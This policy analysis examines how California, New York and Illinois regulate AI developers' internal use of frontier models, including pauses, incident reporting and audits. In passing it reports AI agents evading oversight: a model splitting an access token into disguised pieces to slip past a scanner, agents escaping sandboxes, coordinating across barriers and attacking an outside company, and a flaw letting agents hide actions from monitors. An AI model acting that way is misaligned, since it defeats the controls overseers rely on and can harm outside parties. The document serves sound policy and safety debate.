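A ban on using a new model for its first 30 days would stop safety researchers from studying it during that time. It would also delay any research that the model itself was going to do. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents that studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, worked for a total of 800 hours. Ten agents sharing that work equally would finish in a little over three days, so the wait would last nine times as long as the research. Little would be lost if the previous model could do the job nearly as well, but researchers can't use an old model to learn how a new one misbehaves. One reason not to exempt research agents from the ban is that they are well placed to corrupt the research, and a false result could reassure people who ought to be worried.

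A reporting duty could discourage developers from looking for problems at all. Looking pays for a company if

f × (v − r) > s

where f is the chance that a search finds a serious flaw, v is what the company gains by finding it in time to fix it, r is the cost of having to report it, and s is the cost of the search. Suppose a search costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that is worth $30 million to fix. Without a duty to report, the search brings in $3 million on average and is worth doing. If a report would lead to $25 million in lawsuits and lost business, the average gain falls to $500,000, and a company that cared only about money would rather not know. If r is greater than v, even a free search is a bad bargain.

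Under SB 53, a developer takes on fairly little legal risk by disclosing a flaw in its model. The California law penalises developers for failing to report, lying or breaking their own frameworks, but not simply for having a flawed model. However, other laws can punish a company for what it admits. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, cites what the state describes as the company's own admissions.

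There is little sign so far that OpenAI has stopped investigating its models' behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, about three weeks after California's subpoena, a review of OpenAI's models' activity had led the company to warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. But the state did not sue until November, and outsiders would struggle to tell if the company became less candid after that.

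A developer that chooses not to look for flaws also can't count on them staying hidden. Hugging Face found the July intrusion by itself. A law can discourage deliberate ignorance by requiring certain searches, or by treating a company more harshly when it missed something that an ordinary review would have caught.

Disclosure rules seem unlikely to take up much of researchers' time with paperwork. The highest estimate of a year's reporting is 1,140 hours, which is about one working day for the roughly 150 product engineers that Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work in spring 2026. This comparison somewhat understates the burden, because a good risk report needs the few people who understand the evidence, and they are often the ones running the experiments. Computing is a larger burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)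 estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and this overhead applies to safety tests too.

### How rules could help

Safety teams are often short of time before a model goes into use. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April, before any of the July incidents, it stopped all changes to them for about a month, found faults in more than 10%, and returned those to use only after repairing them. Human reviewers had been dismissing some of the automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A mandatory waiting period would give staff at every developer similar time for repairs, whether or not their managers wanted it. But managers could spend that time improving the product unless the law required specific safety work.

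Rules could also make companies share what goes wrong. Anthropic searched its records in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it later used the details OpenAI published to build the simulations for its deliberately flawed model. A 1974 plane crash illustrates the value of such sharing. A TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

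A legal duty might also give safety staff more authority when their advice threatens a launch date. The pressure to launch on time is considerable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August that the two companies' different approaches to pausing could lead them to release models at different times while both prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has since voluntarily given its staff more authority. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its teams must immediately stop the training run or evaluation if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

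A company can drop such a procedure when it becomes inconvenient. If OpenAI wrote the procedure into its published framework, California could penalise it for not following it. OpenAI could still rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, which would be awkward just before a launch.

### What the 2026 pauses cost and taught

No law required any of these pauses. The costs and lessons are the companies' own accounts.

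| Pause | Length | Reported cost | Reported lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from internal use | Not stated; limited access resumed several weeks before 20 July | No figure | Existing tests had missed failures that appeared in long sessions |
| Anthropic halted cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Internal tests briefly; outside tests until some time in August | No figure | It had relied largely on a single layer of defence |
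| Anthropic stopped training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | No figure | Some environments needed review by hand or better monitoring |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer; its largest run for longer | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" | Its monitoring had not covered all training and use with tools |
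| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | No figure | Its agents could escape sandboxes and reach the internet |

Staff discovered the withdrawn model's faults only by using it, which is the best evidence against a simple waiting period. In one session that OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of digital key, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and later rejoined them. Each step looked acceptable alone. OpenAI also found that its models forgot instructions during long tasks and behaved better after being trained to remember them. An official relying on the tests OpenAI had at the time could have waited 30 days and still approved the faulty model. A rule requiring close monitoring and a small group of users at first would have suited this case better.

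An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon called the model "well loved" and said that the company withdrew it "at expense to internal acceleration", according to Transformer. He thought the withdrawal boded well for safety.

Anthropic's halt to outside evaluations directly reduced the safety information it had. Its partners offer an independent view and more varied scenarios than it could build alone, and during the pause it had neither when assessing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models. It used the time to build a system that recognises attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. It also changed how testers should word their instructions. A model told "you do not have internet access" may treat a real website as part of the exercise, so testers should instead tell it not to use the internet.

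These improvements did not settle why the models had behaved as they did. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution to test whether a model will break the rules when it can't otherwise succeed. A critical forum post, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, points out that the company reported finding no damage to systems outside its sandboxes but never said that its models had not tried to escape.

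OpenAI's summer pause also affected safety researchers. The company stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters, then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems, which implies that some of that work had stopped. A government that ordered a pause would need to be able to review and prioritize work in the same way.

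In September, OpenAI needed to run AI agents to end its 11-day pause in training frontier models. It had teams of agents attack its own sandboxes. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and ways to communicate across the barriers meant to separate them. An order forbidding all internal use would have blocked these tests. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows a provisional emergency order to last 45 days, about four times as long as this pause, so how an order treats safety work would matter a good deal.

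According to the companies' accounts, pausing can both interrupt safety research and produce it. It is impossible to know how much research they would have done without pausing. They also chose when to stop and which work to resume first, and a statute would have to allow for that flexibility.

### Exempting safety tests

Legislators could free safety testing from a waiting period, but a complete exemption would cover the tests that caused the July incidents. A better exemption would replace the wait with conditions on how the test runs. The practices that Anthropic now asks of its outside testers would be a good start:

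- The test runs in a hardened sandbox, by default without internet access.
- Before it begins, the tester has the model try to break out, under close human supervision.
- The tester checks that the task can be solved, since models often look for other routes when it can't.
- A monitor watches throughout and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

The experiment with the deliberately flawed model seems to fit the purpose well, because the model's actions had no effect outside the simulation. OpenAI's July test would have failed at least the last condition, because nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning.

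A developer could abuse the exemption by calling ordinary development a safety test. For example, months of practice at finding software flaws would both measure and improve an agent's hacking ability. The automated alignment researchers raise a harder problem, because a better way to supervise strong models could also make a commercial model more useful. The law could end the exemption once any code, data or weights from an experiment went into a product or a successor model. That is clearer than a test based on purpose, like the EU's exclusion for scientific research, but an engineer could still rewrite the method from memory.

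### Protecting honest reports

Aviation has a partial answer to the fear of reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot sends a report within ten days and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

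An AI version could let developers report near misses to a body that cannot punish them, which would lower r in the formula. A developer might abuse it by reporting every minor oddity to gain protection for the one that mattered, or by describing a risk it had knowingly taken as an accident. Aviation's exclusions would address some of this. A developer that had ignored earlier warnings about the same weakness should lose its protection, and people outside the company who suffered harm should still be able to sue. The FAA forgives an individual, but an AI report would usually come from a company, so employees would also need protection of their own. Otherwise, the company could gain immunity and then dismiss the person who found the problem.

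Anthropic has proposed another way to make reporting less frightening, in a draft federal bill it showed to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, says that outside evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Only the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge for a halt, and only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California calls catastrophic. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. A company could therefore report another break-in like July's with little fear of a shutdown, though it might perhaps still fear a lawsuit. It might also be tempted to estimate every risk just below the threshold. The evaluators are meant to prevent this, but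 the developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on their findings.

### Delaying publication

Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it helps attackers, so security researchers usually tell the software's maintainers first. OpenAI followed this practice during its September pause, when it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions and a public record of the flaw after OpenAI told them. A law could treat flaws in AI models and their safeguards the same way, with a confidential report immediately and a public one after the fix.

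A company could stretch this delay by never finishing the repair, or by finishing it just after a product launch, and outsiders might not be able to tell. METR and Redwood found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this. A fixed limit, such as the 90 days that Google's security researchers normally give software makers, would stop a company from delaying indefinitely.

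Even a 90-day delay can be too long for other developers. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic reported its own intrusions nine days later. If OpenAI had waited 90 days, Anthropic might not have started looking for intrusions until 19 October. The law would need to let officials warn other developers during the delay, without passing on details that would help an attacker.

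## How California's bills came to cover internal use

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier AI, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have restricted internal use directly. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mostly requires developers to report on it. For much of the summer of 2025, the draft would have required them to publish those reports.

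### SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It imposed duties on developers in two stages. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol.

The second stage applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything other than training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. The developer first had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill forbade both release and such use.

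If SB 1047 had been law, Anthropic would have had to finish this assessment of Mythos Preview before its engineers started using the model in February 2026. The bill left the judgement to the developer, so Anthropic would not have needed permission. But a developer that found an unreasonable risk would have had to keep the model out of use, which no disclosure rule requires.

The bill would have been harder to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. A court might have had to decide whether a test with reduced safeguards and no monitoring was a "reasonable" evaluation. The duties that began before training would have applied either way.

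In 2024 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called risk assessments before use and release "the bare minimum" and stressed that the bill would prohibit use "only in extreme cases". The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

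Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and got several of them. Early versions would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. Amendments in August 2024 removed the division and the perjury penalty. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not fully endorse it.

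Even after the amendments, the vetoed bill would have set up a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, set auditing standards and update which models the law covered, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025. Developers would also have needed independent audits. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation.

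### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before regulating AI, and that developers should face severe consequences for bad conduct. But he objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that any rules should be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

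The parts of the message the committee reprinted do not mention internal use. Newsom's preference for rules based on the setting could support either side, because a company's own research cluster might count as a high-risk setting or as an ordinary office.

His complaint about size is also a poor guide to what he would accept, because he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. One explanation is that a badly placed threshold does less damage when it triggers reports than when it triggers a ban on use.

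### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

It argues for transparency because AI companies know far more than anyone else about their models' risks. It compares this with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. It also points out that companies can disclose only what they know, and that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own technology. It therefore recommends independent evaluation as well as disclosure.

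On internal use, the report warns that capable systems may learn to deceive people and get around safety mechanisms. It concludes that oversight is critical for both "internal testing and safety controls" and the outputs outsiders receive. Like Stix and colleagues, it notes that rules on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies.

That is a good reason to cover internal use, but it doesn't settle who should receive the information or how much of it. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, went somewhat further in a letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), claiming that the bill's requirement to manage internal-use risks "directly" mirrored the report's recommendations. It acknowledged that the report endorsed no particular bill.

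### SB 53 in July 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, before Wiener added rules on internal use, so the vote is not evidence of support for those rules.

Legislators were still unsure how seriously to take the danger. The day before the Senate vote, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee held a hearing on AI risks. Its background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), describes the risks from frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote", but adds that the consequences could be catastrophic.

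Wiener added duties for frontier developers on 8 July, three weeks after the expert report. Encode AI (2025), another co-sponsor, presented the amendments as a way to write the experts' recommendations into law. Three provisions dealt with internal use:

- A developer's published safety protocol had to describe "in specific detail" how it would test for and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model would circumvent oversight.
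- The protocol had to give a schedule, in days, for reporting the assessments.
- The developer had to publish the assessments on its website, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

The committee strengthened the bill on 16 July by requiring yearly independent audits from 2030, though these would check only whether a developer had followed its own protocol and written it clearly. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that members approved the bill 9–0 despite renewed industry objections.

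A less noticed amendment would have mattered more for internal use. SB 53 required developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, and the amendment would have made the first time a model reached one a "critical safety incident". The developer would have had 15 days to tell the attorney general, whether or not it planned to release the model. This was the closest SB 53 came to a trigger based on measured capability, although each developer would have chosen its own thresholds.

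### From public assessments to confidential summaries

Confidential summaries replaced the public assessments at some point between 17 July, when the committee's amendments entered the bill, and 5 September. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) lists another version dated 2 September, so the change may have come before the 5 September version. Several other provisions on internal use changed as well.

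| Provision | July, with the committee's amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use assessments | The developer publishes them, on a schedule it chooses | The developer sends OES confidential summaries, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Account of how the developer handles internal risk | Testing procedures "in specific detail" | Its general approach |
| Review before extensive internal use | Not mentioned | The framework must cover it |
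| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | Reportable, unless a test was designed to provoke it | Reportable only if it also shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a dangerous capability | Reportable | Not reportable |
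| Question about internal use on the incident form | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |

Some of these changes made the bill stronger. The July text did not require a separate review before extensive internal use, a phrase that the final law leaves undefined. It also set no default frequency for the assessments, so a developer could have chosen a very long interval between them. The September text required a developer to "comply with" its framework as well as write and implement it.

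The narrower definition of an incident was a serious loss. During ordinary internal work, OpenAI's long-running model split an access token into disguised pieces to get past a scanner. The July wording would probably have made such an episode reportable, but under the enacted wording a developer can argue that it did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face would also have been easier to classify as an incident under the July wording, which counted damage to property, including intangible property. The theft of an unreleased model, which worries the America First Policy Institute most, would have been reportable under either wording.

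The effect of dropping the publication requirement is harder to judge. Developers could have redacted the public assessments heavily or written them less candidly, but outside researchers could have compared companies and noticed which tests were missing. Under the final law, that work is left to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES).

The legislature seems to have given little thought to staffing the review of incident reports. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight new positions and $2 million a year for work that included enforcing the bill and reviewing the reports. By then the department was still responsible for enforcement, but the bill sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). The analysis included no estimate of what OES would need.

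The expert report did little to settle whether the assessments should be public. In July the committee argued that publishing them would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" prepare for risks that arise before release, and it quoted the report's passage on internal oversight. In September the committee quoted the same passage in support of confidential summaries.

### Whether companies caused the change

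Transformer reported that the public version "faced fierce opposition from companies" and that legislators dropped it after negotiations. A second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and dated 11 September, supports most of this account. It lists the removal of internal-use assessments from public disclosure among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other listed changes include dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

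It is less clear which companies wanted the assessments kept private. The letters in the committee's analyses come mainly from trade associations, and their objections in July were broader. The Chamber of Progress complained about the detailed reports that developers would have to publish when they released a model. It thought even describing a redaction could reveal business strategy. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared publishing a detailed account of a developer's cybersecurity to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. This is a fair objection to publishing details of how a company protects its weights, but a weaker objection to publishing the conclusion of a risk assessment.

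| Organisation | Position on SB 53 in September 2025 | View of the confidential summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support | Listed them among the bill's main requirements |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association | Oppose unless amended | Thought every three months unnecessary and feared leaks |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Not discussed in its reprinted letter, which predates them |
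| OpenAI, Meta | Not on the committee's lists | None recorded there |

OpenAI and Meta are not on the lists, but they may still have taken part in the negotiations. Companies can lobby in private meetings or through trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Meta and Google. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, but mainly to ask that California treat developers as complying with its rules if they follow comparable federal or European ones.

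Anthropic's letter of support describes the version with confidential summaries, so it is also little evidence of the company's view of the earlier text. Anthropic did have some influence before that version. When the committee added a $100 million revenue threshold in July, it noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules.

The trade associations kept objecting after the assessments became confidential. In September the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the expert report "warns against this level of disclosure". In the passage they quoted, the report advises care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" but accepts that companies can publish general information about risks. A confidential summary doesn't have to describe any particular vulnerability,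 so the quotation doesn't support their objection.

Other groups had little time to respond. The committee warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have updated their positions, because the new text had appeared only the week before. At the hearing, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limited each side to two main witnesses with two minutes each, which allowed eight minutes of main testimony on the rewritten bill (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

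Transformer's explanation is therefore well supported as an account of opponents in general, but the letters and analyses do not show that any particular developer demanded the change.

The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate approved the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### The final duties on internal use

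The enacted text, as archived by AGORA, deals with internal use in five places:

- **Managing the risk.** A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".
- **Reviewing it.** The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
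- **Protecting the weights.** The framework must explain how the developer secures the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.
- **Sending summaries.** The developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives OES in writing.
- **Reporting incidents.** Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, and the form asks whether the incident involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

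The law requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches the review before extensive use, and then to comply with that framework. The law does not specify what the review must involve, so a developer that promises a cursory review has a much lighter duty than one that promises a thorough review.

The schedule for summaries is flexible too. A developer that prefers to report every six months has to tell OES in writing, but the law doesn't require OES to agree. If the state thought the interval unreasonable, the attorney general could sue. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That rule should cover statements in a confidential summary.

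A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not have to publish a framework or send summaries, but it must report a critical safety incident that begins during internal use.

SB 53 also allows OES to let developers follow any future federal rules on incident reporting instead of California's, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. This option applies only to the section on incidents. A different section requires internal-use summaries, so developers would still have to send them unless Congress overrode the state law.

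### The auditing bills

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern outside checks on AI. As introduced, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers' products. Neither version made internal use a trigger for new duties.

They could still affect internal use indirectly. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had put off SB 53's audits until 2030 because people had told the expert group that the auditing industry was immature and had no agreed standards. A register or certification scheme could help that industry develop, which would weaken one argument against restoring the audits. Restored audits like those in the July text would cover how a developer handles internal use, because auditors would check compliance with the whole safety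 protocol.

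## Why disclosure rather than approval became the compromise

New York and Illinois enacted laws much like SB 53 within ten months of its signing. In adopting disclosure, California and New York gave up a standard of conduct that would have required developers to take reasonable care and hold back models that were too dangerous. None of the three states had been choosing between disclosure and approval, and even SB 1047 left the decision to the developer.

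People who disagree about the danger may have settled on disclosure for four reasons, some better documented than others. Disclosure produces evidence, adds little to what leading developers already did, exposes them to less legal risk, and needs only a small regulator.

### The reasons and the evidence for them

The argument about evidence is the best documented. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, based its principles on "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi and twelve others published in November 2026 explains the reasoning. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while late ones may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Developers, who have most of the expertise, design their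 own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check the claims. This account comes partly from people explaining their own idea. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the California expert group and worked on the Carnegie report, and he has since joined Anthropic.

Evidence appeals to both sides because they expect it to show different things. People who think the danger is exaggerated can hope for years of uneventful reports, while those who fear a catastrophe can hope for an early warning. This is an inference about motives, but Dean Ball's position fits it. His light-touch federal proposal, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, leaves accountability to existing common law but still requires transparency from frontier developers.

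SB 53 also builds on what companies were already doing. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce. It is less certain that companies accepted the law for that reason. The explanation also fits the published frameworks better than it fits internal use. Several developers had published frameworks before 2026, but Stix and colleagues found no public evidence in 2025 of how closely companies examined their internal systems. The regular report to the state on internal use was new, and legislators made it confidential to address opponents' concerns.

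There is good evidence that legal risk mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out many of SB 1047's stricter requirements. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded further concessions, such as removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. These changes reduced the legal risk to developers but did not clearly reduce the risk to the state, because a duty to publish risk forecasts is more open to a free speech challenge than a requirement to get a licence to run a model would be.

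The argument about a small regulator is mostly an inference in California's case. Legislators dropped the board that SB 1047 would have created and sent the reports to an existing emergency office, but they may simply have been removing another target for opponents. The argument is explicit in Utah. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* defends H.B. 286, a disclosure bill, partly because it would create no new agency and no private right to sue. New York is a counterexample, since it set up a dedicated AI office, charges developers for it, and still chose disclosure.

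A simpler explanation is that governors refused to sign anything stronger. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act only if it was amended. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) describes the same pattern across AI legislation, in which state lawmakers returned with narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broad ones.

State legislators, safety groups and a few large developers agreed to the compromise, but others did not. California's main business groups opposed SB 53 to the end. The White House told Utah's leaders that H.B. 286 was "unfixable", although the bill dealt only with transparency, safety planning, incident reports and whistleblowers.

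### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. In a paper written before Governor Hochul signed it, Americans for Responsible Innovation presented the Act as the better law. As passed, the Act required developers to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state would have had grounds to act against a company with poor precautions even if the company had described them accurately.

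The amendments removed most of that advantage. Under the amended Act, as in California, a developer describes its own approach and must follow it.

New York's regulators kept the power to write rules, which could matter a great deal for internal use. Transformer points out that these rules could in theory specify what developers' reports must contain, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to do the same.

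Illinois followed with much less opposition. Its bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using "the same core regulatory template". Illinois requires developers' frameworks to cover internal use much as California does, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). Developers will also send the state periodic summaries, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

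The requirements for frameworks, incident reports and audits start on 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Only the disclosure statements and the ban on false statements begin in 2027.

The bill's main addition is a yearly audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Cooley (2026), another law firm. (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's law required a single audit, but Cooley is probably more reliable.) TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. That may be true, but it does not answer TechNet's complaint about the lack of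 standards.

Illinois audits will cover internal use, but only by checking developers against their own frameworks. An auditor can ask for the logs if a developer has promised to monitor every agent with access to training code, but will have very little to check if the developer has promised only "appropriate oversight". In July 2026, an auditor could have faulted OpenAI for running its cybersecurity tests without monitors only if OpenAI had promised to monitor such tests. Audits are also yearly, while internal use may last only a few weeks, so an auditor might not discover a skipped review until most of a year later. The state will still learn more than the public, because its emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full audit reports.

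### The first year of filings

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a large developer on the default schedule should have sent California about three summaries of its internal-use assessments by the end of September. The public does not know which companies filed, what they wrote or whether an official questioned any of it.

The important public facts about internal use in 2026 came from a victim, the developers' own announcements, outside evaluators and a subpoena. The summaries may have warned officials privately, but judging by the public record, disclosure has achieved little so far for internal use.

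Thomas Woodside, whose Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, told Transformer that there is "nothing requiring those safety practices to meet any minimum bar for quality". Transformer imagines a developer reporting to OES that its newest model is directing robot dogs to make employees build bioweapons. It suggests that the office's science adviser could do no more than write a strongly worded email to the attorney general. The example is a joke and somewhat unfair, since making bioweapons is already a crime. But it is close to the truth for dangerous practices that are lawful, such as letting an unmonitored agent edit training code.

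Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wrote that the Hugging Face break-in "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" as reportable in any of the three states, and criticised legislators for setting the bar so high that "almost nothing qualifies". California's definition largely supports his view. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in, so the categories that require death or injury do not apply, and no published account suggests losses close to the threshold for a catastrophe.

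Only the rule on deception leaves much room for argument. A regulator could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI by escaping their sandbox and coordinating through an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI could reply that the agents evaded its controls without misleading anyone. The regulator would also have to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. In Illinois, according to Hunton, deception counts only "outside a controlled test". The July attack began in a test but spread to another company's servers, so it is hard to call the test controlled. Arnold's use of "seemingly" is fair because no court has ruled on any of this.

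California's incident form includes a question about internal use, but the question is useful only if somebody has to fill in the form. An internal agent could break into dozens of outside companies without hurting anyone, and its developer might not have to report it.

### The case against SB 53 as a national standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" for the whole country. It objects that nobody systematically verifies what companies report, that the law sets no standard for their precautions, that a federal copy would be hard to update, and that officials would have no emergency powers. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

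The group's sharpest criticism is that SB 53 sets no standard for what a company's framework must achieve. As the group reads the law, a company could in effect publish a framework saying that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A well-known developer would be unlikely to try this, because customers, journalists and its own staff would read the framework. Nobody outside the state government reads the internal-use summaries, so fear of embarrassment does much less to improve them. The lack of a standard is therefore a bigger problem for internal use than for release.

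The objection that laws are hard to update is stronger against a federal law than a California one. California's legislature can amend SB 53 every year, while a federal law may stay unchanged for a decade. The group therefore wants a federal agency to be able to change which models and developers the law covers and which incidents they must report.

John Bailey makes the best general defence of these laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and says it holds developers to their safety commitments. A state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework or lying about risk, which it could not easily do when frameworks were voluntary. Bailey's argument supports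 starting with disclosure, so someone who wants audits or minimum standards later could agree with it.

Much of what the critics want is also better disclosure. After an August event on the summer's incidents, Arnold called for mandatory incident reports with a power to investigate, and for "greater visibility into internal deployments", according to LawAI. He also wanted governments to prepare their response before the next major incident. None of this would require a developer to get permission before using a model. The most urgent change is probably to widen the definition of an incident to include any unauthorised entry into an outside system. That definition would have covered the July attack whether it counted as testing or use.

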